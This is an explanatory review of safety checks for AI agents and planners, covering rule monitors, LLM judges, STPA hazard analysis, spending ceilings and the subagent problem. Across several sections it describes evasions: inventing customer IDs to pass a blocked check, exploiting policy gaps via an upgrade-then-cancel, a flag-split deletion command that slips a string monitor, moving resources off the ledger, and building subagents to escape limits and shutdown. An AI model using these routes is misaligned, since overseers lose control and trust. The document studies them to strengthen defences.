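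AgentSpec uses rules that name a triggering action, a condition to test and a response, such as blocking the action. According to Dantas and colleagues, its developers report that it prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. Each rule took milliseconds to evaluate. In SOTERIA's tests, however, the share of tasks that agents using AgentSpec completed or abandoned without a violation ranged from 46.5% to 93.0%. For these tests, He and colleagues translated their own rules into AgentSpec's format, which may not have suited rules that link a call to the results of earlier calls. A guardrail's score on one set of rules is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform on another.

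Agent-C intervenes earlier, while the language model is still writing the call. A model produces text in small pieces, and Agent-C uses a logic solver to exclude pieces that would lead to a forbidden call, so the model writes a permitted one instead. On retail and airline tasks, this raised conformance from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5 and from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 also completed 70.6% of tasks, up from 66.1%.

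Blocking unsafe actions can work poorly when the agent has no permitted alternative. In a study by Sah and colleagues that Dantas and colleagues discuss, a guardrail stopped up to 94% of the unsafe actions that two smaller language models attempted, but in most settings the models still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the guardrail blocked an action, the models invented customer identifiers to get past the authentication check, and kept inventing new ones when those failed. Dantas and colleagues give this finding their lowest certainty rating because it comes from one unreplicated study. But it is consistent with the results above, in which Agent-C and SOTERIA both did well by giving the agent something else to do.

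### Language models as judges

A developer can avoid formal rules by giving a language model the policy and asking it to judge whether an action complies. Such a judge can also cover rules that are hard to formalise, such as a ban on misleading the customer. SOTERIA's comparison included a judge built with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, using the same language model as the agent. It often helped little. On the airline tasks, Opus committed 11 violations both with and without it. The comparison may be unfair to judges. As He and colleagues describe it, this judge was given the proposed action, its arguments and the policy. If it saw nothing else, it could not have known whether the agent had already run the flown-status check.

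*RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate when a judge is right. The judge, a language model, first decides whether a robot's plan obeys a rule written in English and explains its decision. A small neural network then maps the plan and explanation to a single point in an abstract space. The researchers trained this network on 400 plans for which a formal checker had provided the correct answers, so that cases the judge got right cluster in one area and cases it got wrong cluster in another. They call the first group "safe", even though it includes plans that the judge correctly found to break the rule.

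For a new plan, RepV measures the distance to the centre of the nearer cluster. It then calculates what share of the examples at least that close, in a separate set of 400, belong to the same kind. In one case, the judge classified a driving plan as breaking the rule "always avoiding pedestrians". RepV estimated a 97.1% chance that the judge was wrong, and the formal checker confirmed that the plan complied.

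RepV was right at least 95% of the time for a simulated car and a wheeled robot, and at least 90% for a legged robot and a drone. Yang and colleagues call its estimate a "probabilistic guarantee", but the guarantee holds only if new plans resemble the examples used to calibrate it. A planner that wrote plans to mislead the judge would break that assumption. By contrast, Dafny's proof about a SOTERIA plan does not depend on where the plan came from.

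A formal checker loses much of this advantage if a language model has to translate every plan for it. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi et al., 2025) tested whether GPT-5 could tell plans that reach their goal from plans that fail. When GPT-5 judged the plans directly, it was right 99.59% of the time. When it translated each plan and its goal into formal language for a checker, the checker's verdict was right 95.89% of the time, excluding the 6.87% of cases that gave no verdict. Using the checker also took about three times as long. Some translations passed the checker without fully reflecting what the plan was meant to do.

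SOTERIA reduces this problem because people check its rules once and then reuse them, and because its monitor examines the agent's proposed calls directly instead of a translation of them.

### Obeying the rules while breaking the policy

These experiments measure conformance to SOTERIA's formal rules, some of which are looser than the policies behind them. The airline's policy sets compensation at $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. The formula He and colleagues print accepts either amount. Another rule requires the flight to be cancelled or delayed, but neither rule ties the amount to which of these happened. An agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay without breaking either rule.

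One of Toolathlon's rules bans destructive deletion commands, which the monitor recognises by searching for four strings, including "rm -rf". The monitor misses "rm -r -f reports", which deletes the same folder as "rm -rf reports" but contains none of the four strings. Schneider has the same problem with the word "send".

An airline task shows how an agent can get round a rule using only permitted actions. The policy allows business-class bookings to be cancelled at any time. An unguarded agent, asked to cancel a booking, upgraded it to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy does not permit, although the benchmark gave the agent full credit. SOTERIA would have blocked the cancellation because the agent had skipped the flown-status check. But none of the 24 rules seems to forbid the upgrade, so an agent that upgraded the booking, looked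 it up again and ran the flown-status check could apparently cancel it and score as fully conformant.

That agent was probably trying to do what the customer asked. A planner with a hidden goal would have reason to search for such gaps, but none of SOTERIA's tests included a planner trying to do harm through permitted actions. The benchmarks consist of ordinary requests, and in the two customer service benchmarks a language model plays the customer. Of seven other systems that Dantas and colleagues compare, only Meta's LlamaFirewall had been explicitly tested against adversaries. Those tests concerned attacks on an agent, which still succeeded 1.75% of the time.

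The airline is also an easy setting because its agent has only 15 kinds of tool call, and each one reads or changes a database in a known way. The crop agency could describe a payment tool just as precisely. But a tool for releasing the organism would need a postcondition stating where the organism will be afterwards, and nobody at the agency knows enough to write it correctly. If they wrote "the organism stays in this field", Dafny would treat that as true. SOTERIA stops an agent when a tool's result contradicts its contract, but by then the organism would already have spread beyond the field.

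## How can reviewers decide which constraints to impose?

SOTERIA's rules came from existing written policies. The crop agency has no such policy. It chose its four constraints because they seemed sensible, and no checker will detect that a fifth is missing. Engineers who design aircraft and chemical plants have the same problem, and some use a procedure that starts from the harm they want to prevent and works back to the constraints.

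### Accidents without broken parts

The procedure rests on the theory that accidents can happen even when every part meets its requirements. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson (2011) argues that complex systems need more than the common approach of making each part more reliable, which assumes that accidents happen because parts fail. She gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed although its landing legs and software both met their requirements. The legs gave off false signals as they unfolded, which was normal, but the software's requirements treated such a signal as a landing, so it shut down the engines. The spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface (Leveson and Thomas, 2018).

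Leveson's alternative is a model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). It treats an accident as a failure to control how the whole system behaves. Broken parts can cause that failure, but so can parts that work as designed and interact badly. Making the system safe then means enforcing constraints on its behaviour. For the lander, one constraint would have been that the engines must keep running until the craft is on the ground.

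A chemical reactor in Britain had an accident of the same kind. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser, which turned rising vapour back into liquid. Every component, including the software, worked as specified, but together they produced a hazardous state. Leveson (2004), in *Software System Safety*, states the constraint that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst enters the reactor. Someone who understood the chemistry had to realise that catalyst without cooling is dangerous, but a reviewer can apply the rule without knowing what the reactor makes.

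Leveson then derives the rule that the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. This rule is easier to check, because a log records the order of the two commands. It has the same form as the airline rule that the agent must check a reservation's flown status before cancelling it. But it is also weaker, because if someone has turned off the water supply, or the computer closes the water valve again too early, the log will show the right order even though no water is flowing.

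### The four steps of STPA

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such constraints. Leveson and Thomas explain it with the automatic brakes of an aircraft.

Analysts first list the *losses*, which can be anything the people concerned find unacceptable, from deaths to leaked data. They then list the *hazards*, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. At a nuclear plant, a release of radioactive material is a hazard, but wind blowing towards a city is not, because the engineers cannot control the wind. Inverting a hazard gives a constraint. If the hazard is that aircraft fly too close together, the constraint is that they keep a minimum distance.

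In the second step, the analysts draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. Each *controller*, whether a person or a program, chooses its orders using a *process model*, its picture of the thing it controls.

Third, the analysts check each order for four ways it could be unsafe. The last column below applies the same list to the crop programme, where the order is to release the organism in a field.

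| How the order is unsafe | Aircraft brakes | Crop programme |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The computer does not brake after landing | Contractors skip a diseased field |
| Given wrongly | It brakes during a normal takeoff | They release the organism next to the region's border |
| Wrong time or order | It brakes too long after touchdown | They start a new field before inspectors report on the last one |
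| Stopped too soon or applied too long | It stops braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed | They keep releasing after the organism has escaped |

In the fourth step, the analysts ask why each unsafe order might occur, or why a safe order might have no effect. For example, the wheel sensors may briefly read zero while the brakes are correcting a skid. The computer's process model then shows a stationary aircraft, so the computer does not brake.

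Leveson and Thomas report that, in comparisons with older methods, STPA has found every accident cause the older methods found, and many more. That is encouraging, though they are not neutral judges of the method.

### Deriving constraints for the crop programme

Suppose the agency wants to prevent two losses, damage to plants outside the region and loss of the harvest inside it. The hazard that could lead to the first loss is the living organism being outside the region. The hazard that could lead to the second is the organism being in more fields than the inspectors have examined, because if it turned out to harm the crop, the agency would find out too late to save the harvest.

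Inverting the first hazard only returns the agency to its old condition that the effects stay inside the region, which nobody can confirm by reading the plan. The control structure is more useful here, because it shows where somebody could refuse to act. The agency instructs contractors, the contractors release the organism, and inspectors report back. The last three rows of the table then give three constraints:

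- Contractors never release the organism within five kilometres of the region's border.
- They never start a new field until the inspectors have reported on the last one.
- They stop all releases as soon as an inspector finds the organism outside the treated fields.

None of the three constraints refers to how the organism ends the disease, so a clerk with a map and a calendar could check whether the written plan respects the first two. The third depends on what happens during the programme, so the clerk can check only that the plan provides for stopping, and the agency must monitor the record as the programme runs. The agency can also enforce all three by keeping the only stock of the organism and handing out just enough for one field at a time.

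The first constraint in the table is of a different kind, because it requires contractors to treat every diseased field. A monitor that only blocks actions cannot enforce this requirement. The requirement also conflicts with the third constraint, because stopping halfway may leave the disease alive in the untreated fields. Leveson describes the same conflict in train doors, which must stay shut unless the train is at a platform but must open anywhere in an emergency. She resolves it with an explicit exception for evacuating a stopped train. The agency would similarly have to decide which loss it considers worse.

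In STPA, analysts must also trace every constraint back to a loss. The agency can trace its budget once it adds wasted money to its list of losses, but it can't yet trace its ban on new agents to anything on the list. Leveson and Thomas advise that if analysts find an important unsafe action that leads to no listed hazard, they may have missed a hazard. The agency has probably also missed a loss, which is that somebody else gains lasting control of laboratories or staff. Once it writes that down, it may notice routes to the same loss that involve no new agents, such as a twenty-year lease.

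### From hazards to rules for a calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to AI agents. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar with three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. The user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. Each tool works as intended, but the agent moves the meeting and sends the user's colleagues an email that discloses the appointment.

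Doshi and colleagues begin with the people affected and what they value. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value prompt notice, so another loss is a late update. From these they derive two requirements, which they turn into two rules that a program could check:

- **Data flow:** The details of an event are private to anyone who is not attending it, and so is anything derived from them. An email must not contain data that is private to its recipient.
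- **Tool sequence:** Directly after changing an event, the agent must send one email to every attendee.

The first rule prevents the leak because the colleagues are not on the appointment's list of attendees. A language model acting as judge would have to recognise from the title that the appointment was sensitive. The rule doesn't require this, much as the reactor rule doesn't require knowledge of the chemistry.

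It is harder to decide which of the agent's own words count as "derived" from a private event, because anything in the calendar may influence what a language model writes after reading it. The most conservative policy that Doshi and colleagues mention forbids sending email after listing events, which is Schneider's ban on sending after reading. But the agent presumably has to list events to find a clash, so this policy would also block the notices that the second rule requires. A more flexible option is to hide unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email.

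The program also needs reliable labels saying which data is private and which tools can send data outside. Doshi and colleagues want every tool to declare these labels in a standard format. They accept that a company may have to restrict its agents to trusted vendors, since a tool's labels could be false. The agent would ask the user when a label is uncertain or the stakes are high. They want these requests to be rare because people who get too many stop paying attention.

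So far, the evidence comes from a model of the agent. Doshi and colleagues described the tools and rules in Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length for a violation. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule a meeting and notify people. A sequence longer than those Alloy searched could still contain a leak, and the program that would intercept real tool calls had not yet been built.

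### Late interventions and policies without an author

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) apply STPA to a whole organisation, a generic AI developer whose coding agents can change the company's own software. They reconstruct the developer's safeguards from public documents. Their list of losses includes people losing control over the company's code or infrastructure, which resembles the loss missing from the crop agency's list.

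In Carlucci and colleagues' control structure, a safety team oversees the engineers and the coding agent, and can shut the agent down. The unsafe command they highlight is a shutdown that arrives after the agent has produced something harmful. This could happen without anything breaking, because the team recognises the problem but its approval procedure takes too long, or because the warning is stuck in a queue. They cite public accounts from OpenAI that describe a 30-minute delay in reviewing what its internal coding agents have done.

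A constraint that only requires a shutdown command would therefore not solve the problem. It must also set a time limit shorter than the time the agent needs to do damage. The crop agency's third constraint needs a time limit too, because if inspectors visit once a month, contractors could go on releasing an escaped organism for weeks without breaking the rule.

Carlucci and colleagues also use STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a related method for finding gaps in the description of a planned system. The public documents describe four controls in some detail: access restrictions, a list of permitted commands, automatic tests of security-relevant code and isolated environments for running agents. But they do not name anyone who writes the policies that these controls enforce. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that somebody inside the company may well write them. If nobody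 does, a series of individually reasonable exceptions might weaken a policy without anyone noticing how much. The documents also name someone with the authority to widen an agent's deployment before a full audit, but nobody with the authority to narrow it.

The crop agency therefore needs somebody to be responsible for the constraints themselves. A monitor that enforces a list of approved fields gives little protection if the contractors can add fields to the list.

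The third method, FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method), examines how ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause an accident. One pattern it suggested is that reviewers who read an agent's explanation before or alongside its code may confirm what the agent said it was doing instead of judging the code independently, even if they are careful and have plenty of time. If so, ignoring the planner's reasoning has an advantage even when the reviewer could follow it. But this remains a hypothesis, because Carlucci and colleagues worked from published descriptions and had no data on how reviewers actually behave.

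### What the reviewer still has to know

STPA lets the agency ignore the planner's reasoning, but the agency still needs a model of the process it wants to control. Leveson writes in her slides that finding the causes of hazards requires some model, "even if only in head of analyst". With the five-kilometre limit, for example, STPA suggested a limit near the border but not its width. Leveson and Thomas leave similar gaps in their own examples, where the brakes must come on within "TBD" seconds of touchdown, meaning that the engineers have yet to determine the number. Aircraft engineers can work it out from physics they understand, whereas the agency's number depends on how far the organism can spread.

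A cautious upper limit would be enough, as in the crop model that assumes the strongest recorded wind. The agency might get the limit from field trials. If it takes the figure from the planner instead, the constraint is no more trustworthy than the planner.

STPA was also designed for systems that do not search for gaps in their constraints. Leveson and Thomas deal with adversaries mainly by asking, in the fourth step, whether somebody could fake, block or alter a signal or order. Their examples involve interference with the controls, such as false wheel-speed readings. A planner with a hidden goal doesn't need to interfere with anything, because it writes the plan that everyone else follows. Carlucci and colleagues say that FRAM assumes people and systems are doing their best, and that an agent deliberately evading its monitors would violate this assumption.

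STPA copes somewhat better, because its constraints, once enforced, stop a malicious contractor as well as a careless one. However, analysts may fail to include something important. Leveson and Thomas call the four kinds of unsafe order "provably complete", but this applies only to orders in the control structure. They describe how rental cars once halted a ferry service in Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with anti-theft devices that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off, and the ferries' movement triggered them. An analyst studying the ferries would have had little reason to include these devices. The stoppage was accidental, but a planner with a hidden goal would look for such omissions.

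The choice of analyst also affects what gets included. Carlucci and colleagues warn that different analysts working from the same sources would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, found a similar difference between language models. They built an STPA tool that runs on language models, used STPA to derive 21 principles for how such a tool should analyse a system, and then had the tool analyse its own design. It recovered 18 of the principles with a stronger pair of models and 12 with a weaker pair. The scoring program looked for particular wording, so some of the misses may be principles that the models expressed differently. The tool makes the model consider all four kinds of unsafe order for every order it has listed, but this doesn't help with orders the model never listed.

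Carlucci and colleagues reply that variation is normal for such methods, which are meant to make analysts' judgements open to audit, not to eliminate them. Tetteh and colleagues' tool supports such audits by recording the model and settings behind each analysis. This is an improvement on choosing constraints by instinct, because a farmer who thinks five kilometres is too narrow can see which hazard the limit is meant to prevent, ask where the number came from and produce evidence against it. A missing loss is harder to challenge, but the list is short enough for outsiders to read and add to. They can do so without understanding the plan, though they may need to know more about the organism than the agency does.

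## Can a resource ceiling hold when a planner acts through intermediaries?

The earlier budget proof covered one account and three kinds of step (order, pay and cancel). A real crop programme would also hire contractors, and its planner might delegate work to other AI agents with their own money. These are *intermediaries*, the people, firms or programs through which a planner acts or obtains resources. A *resource ceiling* is an upper limit on the money, computation, energy or material that a plan may use. The ceiling can hold through any number of intermediaries if one ledger controls everything they spend, but it is much harder to define when they bring their own resources.

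Running agents with no ceiling can be expensive. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes an engineering team that set up four research agents in late 2025 without a budget limit. Two of the agents got stuck in a loop of requests for clarification, and after eleven days the team received a bill for $47,000.

### Permissions and balances

Suppose first that the system is closed, so every payment passes through one ledger. One approach is to give each agent a signed permission that states the most it may spend, as in the Agent Identity Protocol (Prakash 2026, *AIP*). An agent that delegates a task adds a signed block to its own permission, and the block can narrow the permission but never widen it. An entry of "budget:50" means the holder may spend up to 50 cents.

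A parent agent with a 50-cent permission can issue four permissions of 50 cents each. None of them exceeds the parent's limit, so all four pass verification, and the four workers can spend $2 between them. Cutting each permission to 30 cents still allows $1.20. A single worker could also make several purchases on one permission, because the verifier keeps no running total. Prakash states that the figure is a ceiling for each permission and leaves the total to the software that runs the agents.

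In Prakash's tests, the protocol rejected all 100 attempts to widen a permission, for example by raising its budget. In a second test, it rejected all 600 attacks, which included forged and expired permissions. But none of the six types of attack used several valid permissions that together exceeded the limit.

The remedy is to subtract each allowance from the parent's balance. A parent with 50 cents that gives 20 to one worker and 30 to a second has nothing left for a third. Ye and Tan call this a conservation law, under which the children's budgets may not total more than the parent's. The rule works at any depth of delegation, and applying it doesn't require deciding whether a worker counts as a new agent.

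*AESP* (Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that make cryptocurrency payments. The Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol reserves a sub-agent's limit from the parent's remaining budget and debits the parent for whatever the sub-agent spends. It also checks the balance and reserves the money in a single step, so that two agents making requests at the same moment can't both spend the same money.

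However, AESP keeps a separate limit for each currency and has no combined cap, so an owner who allows the equivalent of $100 in each of five currencies has allowed $500 in total. The guarantee also fails if agents can sign payments without going through the program that checks them. Wang's software has 208 tests of its own. Wang hypothesises that the software blocks at least 90% of unauthorised transactions and sets out a method for testing this.

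*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) sets six ceilings on such things as computing cost, irreversible effects and the number of times agents may delegate. The ceilings can only fall as authority passes down a chain, and whatever the agents above have already used counts against each agent's ceilings. The system gave the expected answer in all 99 test scenarios, which used chains of two to eight steps.

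Muruaga proves that no agent in a chain can reach more than the agent that delegated to it. But four workers with 50 cents each can satisfy that condition and still exceed their parent's budget together, so the ledger must also add up what workers under the same parent use. The ceilings also apply to only one session at a time. In one of Muruaga's tests, the system allowed an attacker to read data in one session and send it out in another. A budget that resets each session has the same weakness.

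### Payments in doubt

A ledger also needs a rule for payments whose cost or outcome nobody knows yet. Ye and Tan tested their conservation law on 50 research tasks, each shared among three agents. The agents' budgets never added up to more than the total. But one agent used 56,000 tokens (the units of text by which providers bill) on a budget of 40,000 before the monitor halted it. The monitor could not prevent the overrun because the cost of a call to a language model is known only when the call ends. Before each call starts, the system could prevent this by reserving the most that the call could cost, provided that maximum is enforceable.

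Lost messages cause a subtler problem. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example in which a coordinator may make two payments and assigns one each to workers A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
3. The coordinator waits, assumes that A has failed, and takes back A's unused allowance.
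4. B receives that allowance and makes a second payment.
5. A's original request, which was only slow, goes through.

The coordinator has now made three payments when it had permission for only two, although the budget balanced at every step. Waiting longer would not have solved the problem, because the coordinator cannot tell a failed payment from one whose confirmation is late.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is to freeze the allowance for a doubtful payment until the payment gateway either confirms the payment or certifies that it never accepted the request and never will. If neither happens, the coordinator can only write the money off, so some money may stay frozen for good. Every unit is therefore always available, in transit, reserved, in doubt, spent or written off, and the six amounts add up to the original grant.

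They also prove that no design can avoid every such drawback. Suppose two workers lose contact with each other while one unassigned dollar remains. Both might spend it if each is allowed to do so without asking, but forbidding both leaves it unusable until they reconnect. The coordinator therefore has to assign the dollar to one of them beforehand. In tests with crashes, repeated messages and late payments, the system stayed within its budget, and the checks caught a deliberately broken version that refunded money after a timeout.

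### When the accounting is wrong

The program that keeps the ledger can also have bugs. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a library that controls which tools an AI agent may use at each stage of a task. When a parent agent hands work to a child agent, the library subtracts the child's allowance from the parent's. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative allowances, so a parent with 50 could give a child −30 and end up with 50 − (−30) = 80.

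An auditor who checked only the total would have missed this, because 80 and −30 still add up to 50. For the same reason, the earlier budget proof needed a second condition, that the amount owed is never negative. Sikaroudi fixed the fault in version 0.0.4, along with another that let agents keep working after their dollar budget ran out. The benchmark in Sikaroudi's paper measures whether agents get a customer's consent before changing a booking, so it would not have revealed either fault. A ledger is simple enough to prove correct, so an agency that relies on one should ask for the proof.

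### Resources outside the ledger

All these results assume that the ledger records every payment. Zhu and Wang, for instance, exclude payments that an agent makes with its own credentials. Outside a closed system, a planner can also earn money, borrow it, attract free help or persuade somebody else to pay. It doesn't need a hidden goal to do this, because extra resources help with almost any task.

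Imagine an American version of the crop programme with a ceiling of $10,000. The planner spends exactly that on a coordinator and on travel. The plan also has these results:

- A seed company wants the programme's disease maps. The planner asks it to pay a spraying contractor $25,000 instead of paying the agency.
- A growers' cooperative borrows $50,000 for equipment, under a contract that lets the planner choose what to buy.
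- A foundation reads the planner's proposal and gives a university laboratory $75,000 to carry out part of it.
- Volunteers contribute work that would have cost $40,000.

The plan has spent $10,000 and directed $200,000. Whether it has kept to its ceiling depends on what the agency counts.

| Resource | Counting spending | Counting control | Counting benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency's account | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
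| Seed company's payment | – | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Cooperative's loan | – | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Foundation's grant | – | – | $75,000 |
| Volunteers' work | – | – | $40,000 |
| **Total** | **$10,000** | **$85,000** | **$200,000** |

Spending is the easiest resource to count and limit, because the agency only has to watch its own account. But the planner can keep spending out of that account by having other people pay its suppliers directly.

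If the ceiling counts all money whose use the planner can decide, whoever owns it, it covers the seed company's payment and the loan. It misses the foundation and the volunteers, who are free to stop whenever they like but may still do exactly what the planner wants if they find it persuasive. A clerk can look for a contract, but no document records how much a foundation relies on a planner's advice.

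Counting benefit covers everything that helps the plan, including the grant and the volunteers' work, but it is hard to decide where to stop. If the programme publishes a leaflet and a thousand farmers each buy $100 of resistant seed, the total rises by another $100,000, even though the agency would probably welcome those purchases. Deciding which purchases the leaflet caused also requires the kind of causal knowledge the agency hoped to do without. And if the planner has a hidden goal, the agency doesn't know what would serve that goal. A new laboratory might look like a gift to the university but be the plan's real purpose.

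The agency also has to decide whether its ceiling applies to the amount at risk at any one time or to the total over the programme. A planner that buys and resells $10,000 of seed twenty times handles $200,000 without ever having more than $10,000 at risk.

The agency could make the system more nearly closed by forbidding the planner to borrow or sign contracts, requiring all income to go into the agency's account, and letting the planner contact only approved people. A monitor can enforce these rules without understanding the plan. However, they would also have deprived the programme of its laboratory work and volunteers, which an honest planner would have wanted too. The agency might prefer to make the planner list every outside contribution it expects, and approve each one separately. That list would only be evidence of what the planner expects, because a dishonest planner would leave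 things out.

### Capping traders without knowing their strategies

Stockbrokers already put ceilings on programs they don't understand. Trading firms keep their strategies secret, even from the brokers who connect them to an exchange. Under the market access rule, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, a broker must set a credit or capital limit for each such customer and automatically block orders that would exceed it. The broker must control the blocking system itself, so the customer cannot switch it off. The SEC also expects brokers to count orders toward the limit when customers place them, without waiting for the trades to go through.

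Knight Capital, a large American broker that the rule covered, lost about $460 million on 1 August 2012 when its controls failed. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, Knight's technicians had installed new software on only seven of eight servers. On the eighth, a signal meant for the new software started an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program split each customer's order into many small child orders. A counter had once stopped it when the customer's order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program, so it kept sending child orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

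Knight's unwanted shares went into an account with a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. The positions grew to several billion dollars while staff tried to work out what was happening. A limit that blocked orders automatically would have stopped the program without anyone having to diagnose the fault.

The rule has a gap that matters more for a planner than for a faulty program. Each broker sees only the orders that pass through its own systems, so a trader who uses five brokers has five limits. The four 50-cent permissions had the same problem. A ledger of all the trader's orders would solve it, but no single broker has one.

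### Counting plutonium

Money is easy to count, whereas physical materials have to be measured. Nuclear inspectors check that nobody has diverted plutonium by drawing up a balance for the whole plant:

missing material = opening stock + material received − material shipped − closing stock

If the measurements were perfect, any result other than zero would mean that plutonium had gone somewhere it should not have. The inspectors would not need to know how or why somebody had removed it.

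Every measurement has some error. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium as the approximate amount needed for one bomb. A large reprocessing plant, such as the one Japan has been building at Rokkasho, can separate about 8,000 kilograms a year. A 1% error on that amount is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs.

Inspectors could reliably detect only an even larger theft. Suppose the error in the yearly balance follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 80 kilograms. If the inspectors accept a false alarm in only 5% of years, they must ignore any shortfall below 1.645 × 80, or about 132 kilograms. For the measured shortfall to exceed that threshold 95% of the time, the theft has to be about 3.29 × 80 = 263 kilograms, enough for 33 bombs.

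More frequent balances make sudden theft easier to detect. With the same 1% error, a monthly balance has a standard deviation of about 6.7 kilograms and would reliably detect the loss of 22 kilograms in a single month. But a thief who took 2 kilograms a month would probably go undetected and have enough for three bombs after a year. So inspectors also use seals and cameras, which can reveal that somebody has opened a container even when the missing amount is too small to measure.

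A small percentage error can make a ceiling useless. If an agency ran £50 million of programmes and could check its invoices only to within 1%, the uncertainty would be £500,000, five times the crop programme's whole budget in the earlier proof. The error would be larger for volunteers' work or borrowed equipment, whose value is partly a matter of opinion. A ceiling works best on a small, separate programme, where any hidden transfer would be a large share of the total.

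### Adding up split transactions

Lawmakers have long dealt with people who split a transaction to stay under a limit. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000. If a bank knows that several cash transactions in one day are by or for the same person, it must add them together, so three deposits of $4,000 count as $12,000. Splitting transactions to avoid the report is a crime. The crop agency could similarly treat all contracts with one supplier as a single contract.

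The planner could respond by using several suppliers that have the same owner. Beneficial-ownership rules address this by requiring companies or banks to identify the people who ultimately own or control a firm. Many of these rules set the ownership threshold at 25%, so five partners with 20% each would all fall below it. Such rules therefore often require identifying who runs the firm as well.

Under American rules, investors must disclose when they hold more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares. They count as holding any shares that they can vote or sell, even through an informal understanding, and investors who act together count as one. A 2008 case tested this definition. The Children's Investment Fund, a London hedge fund, had made contracts under which banks would pay it any gains on shares in the railway company CSX. The banks bought CSX shares to cover those payments. The fund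 had the financial benefit of the shares without owning them or having a formal right to vote them. A judge in New York treated the fund as the owner anyway, because it had used the contracts to avoid disclosure. On appeal, the judges could not agree on when such contracts should count.

Aggregation could also help with a weakness that Wang acknowledges in AESP, which checks each agent separately and cannot detect collusion between two agents. If investigators found the agreement between them, they could apply one limit to both. But aggregation depends on finding a common owner, an agreement or a pattern of payments. In the crop example, the foundation's only tie to the planner is that it read a proposal and liked it, so its $75,000 would stay outside the ceiling.

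## Can a check rule out the creation of new agents?

The crop agency's third constraint was that the programme must not create new agents. A shared ledger can extend a budget to every agent that draws on it, but most limits have no such ledger. Suppose the agency caps the planner's computing time and switches the planner off after the harvest. If the planner has already set up a second AI system on a contractor's server, neither limit applies to that system. A *subagent* is an agent that the planner creates or directs and that acts on the planner's behalf.

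Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, described the problem in *The subagent problem is really hard* (2015). Suppose people give a program a task and a fixed number of computer cycles. It can use a few of them to build a second program, or subagent, with the same task and no limit. It can get around a limit on energy in the same way. An AI that willingly shuts itself down may also have no reason to shut down its subagents.

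A commenter on Armstrong's post pointed out that people are intelligent and still can't reliably build agents that share their goals, so a planner might not be able to either. But a planner made of software may be able to copy itself, which is much easier. The copy would keep any limits that training had built into the planner, but not limits that the agency imposed from outside, such as an off switch.

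### How a subagent escapes a penalty

An *impact measure* is a number meant to express how much an agent's actions change the world compared with a *baseline*, often the agent doing nothing. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), Armstrong gives an example in which penalising impact fails to deal with subagents. Such a penalty might be expected to work without a definition of "subagent", because building a powerful one is a large change.

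A robot gets a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. It also gets a penalty for gaining power, which is measured by how soon it could reach a red button. The red button is eight moves away at the start. If each move of delay cuts the value of reaching it by 10%, the robot's starting score is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. One move from the red button, the score would be 0.9, and the penalty would be the difference, 0.47. The short corridor to the blue button passes beside the red one, so if the penalty counts heavily, the robot takes a long detour that keeps it at least eight moves from the red button.

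The robot also has the parts for a second robot, which it can assemble and send down the short corridor. When the second robot is one move from the red button, the first is still eight moves away, so the first robot's score is still 0.43 and it incurs no penalty.

Building the second robot doesn't change the score either. The first robot sets the second robot's program before attaching the second robot's legs, and the program makes the second robot wait for as long as the first is heading for the red button. The score is calculated as if the first robot heads straight there, in which case the second never moves.

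The trick works only if the first robot gives up control of the second. If the first robot could make the second go south by shouting an order, it could get the red button pressed in one move, and its score would rise to 0.9. A reviewer who looks for subagents by checking who takes the planner's orders would therefore miss the subagent that escapes this penalty, because it doesn't take any.

The obvious repair, scoring the second robot's abilities too, requires a definition of a subagent. Armstrong notes that the second robot could be as brainless as a boulder rolling down the corridor, and it makes little sense to ask how soon a boulder could reach the red button if it tried. Even without a subagent, the first robot can take the short corridor itself if it disables its own ability to turn while walking, because it can then no longer reach the red button from there.

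### Which impact measures a subagent defeats

In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) distinguish measures of what the agent is able to do from measures of the state of the world. Attainable utility preservation, which penalises changes in how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals, is a measure of ability. An agent can avoid the penalty for gaining ability by creating a subagent, as in the corridor, but it is still penalised for losing ability. If the first robot had to give its only legs to an independent second robot, it would be penalised because it could no longer reach the red button.

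Relative reachability penalises an agent only for making states harder for itself to reach, so creating a subagent does not directly defeat the penalty. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent can still gain power, and that a powerful agent can do a lot of damage without making any states harder for itself to reach.

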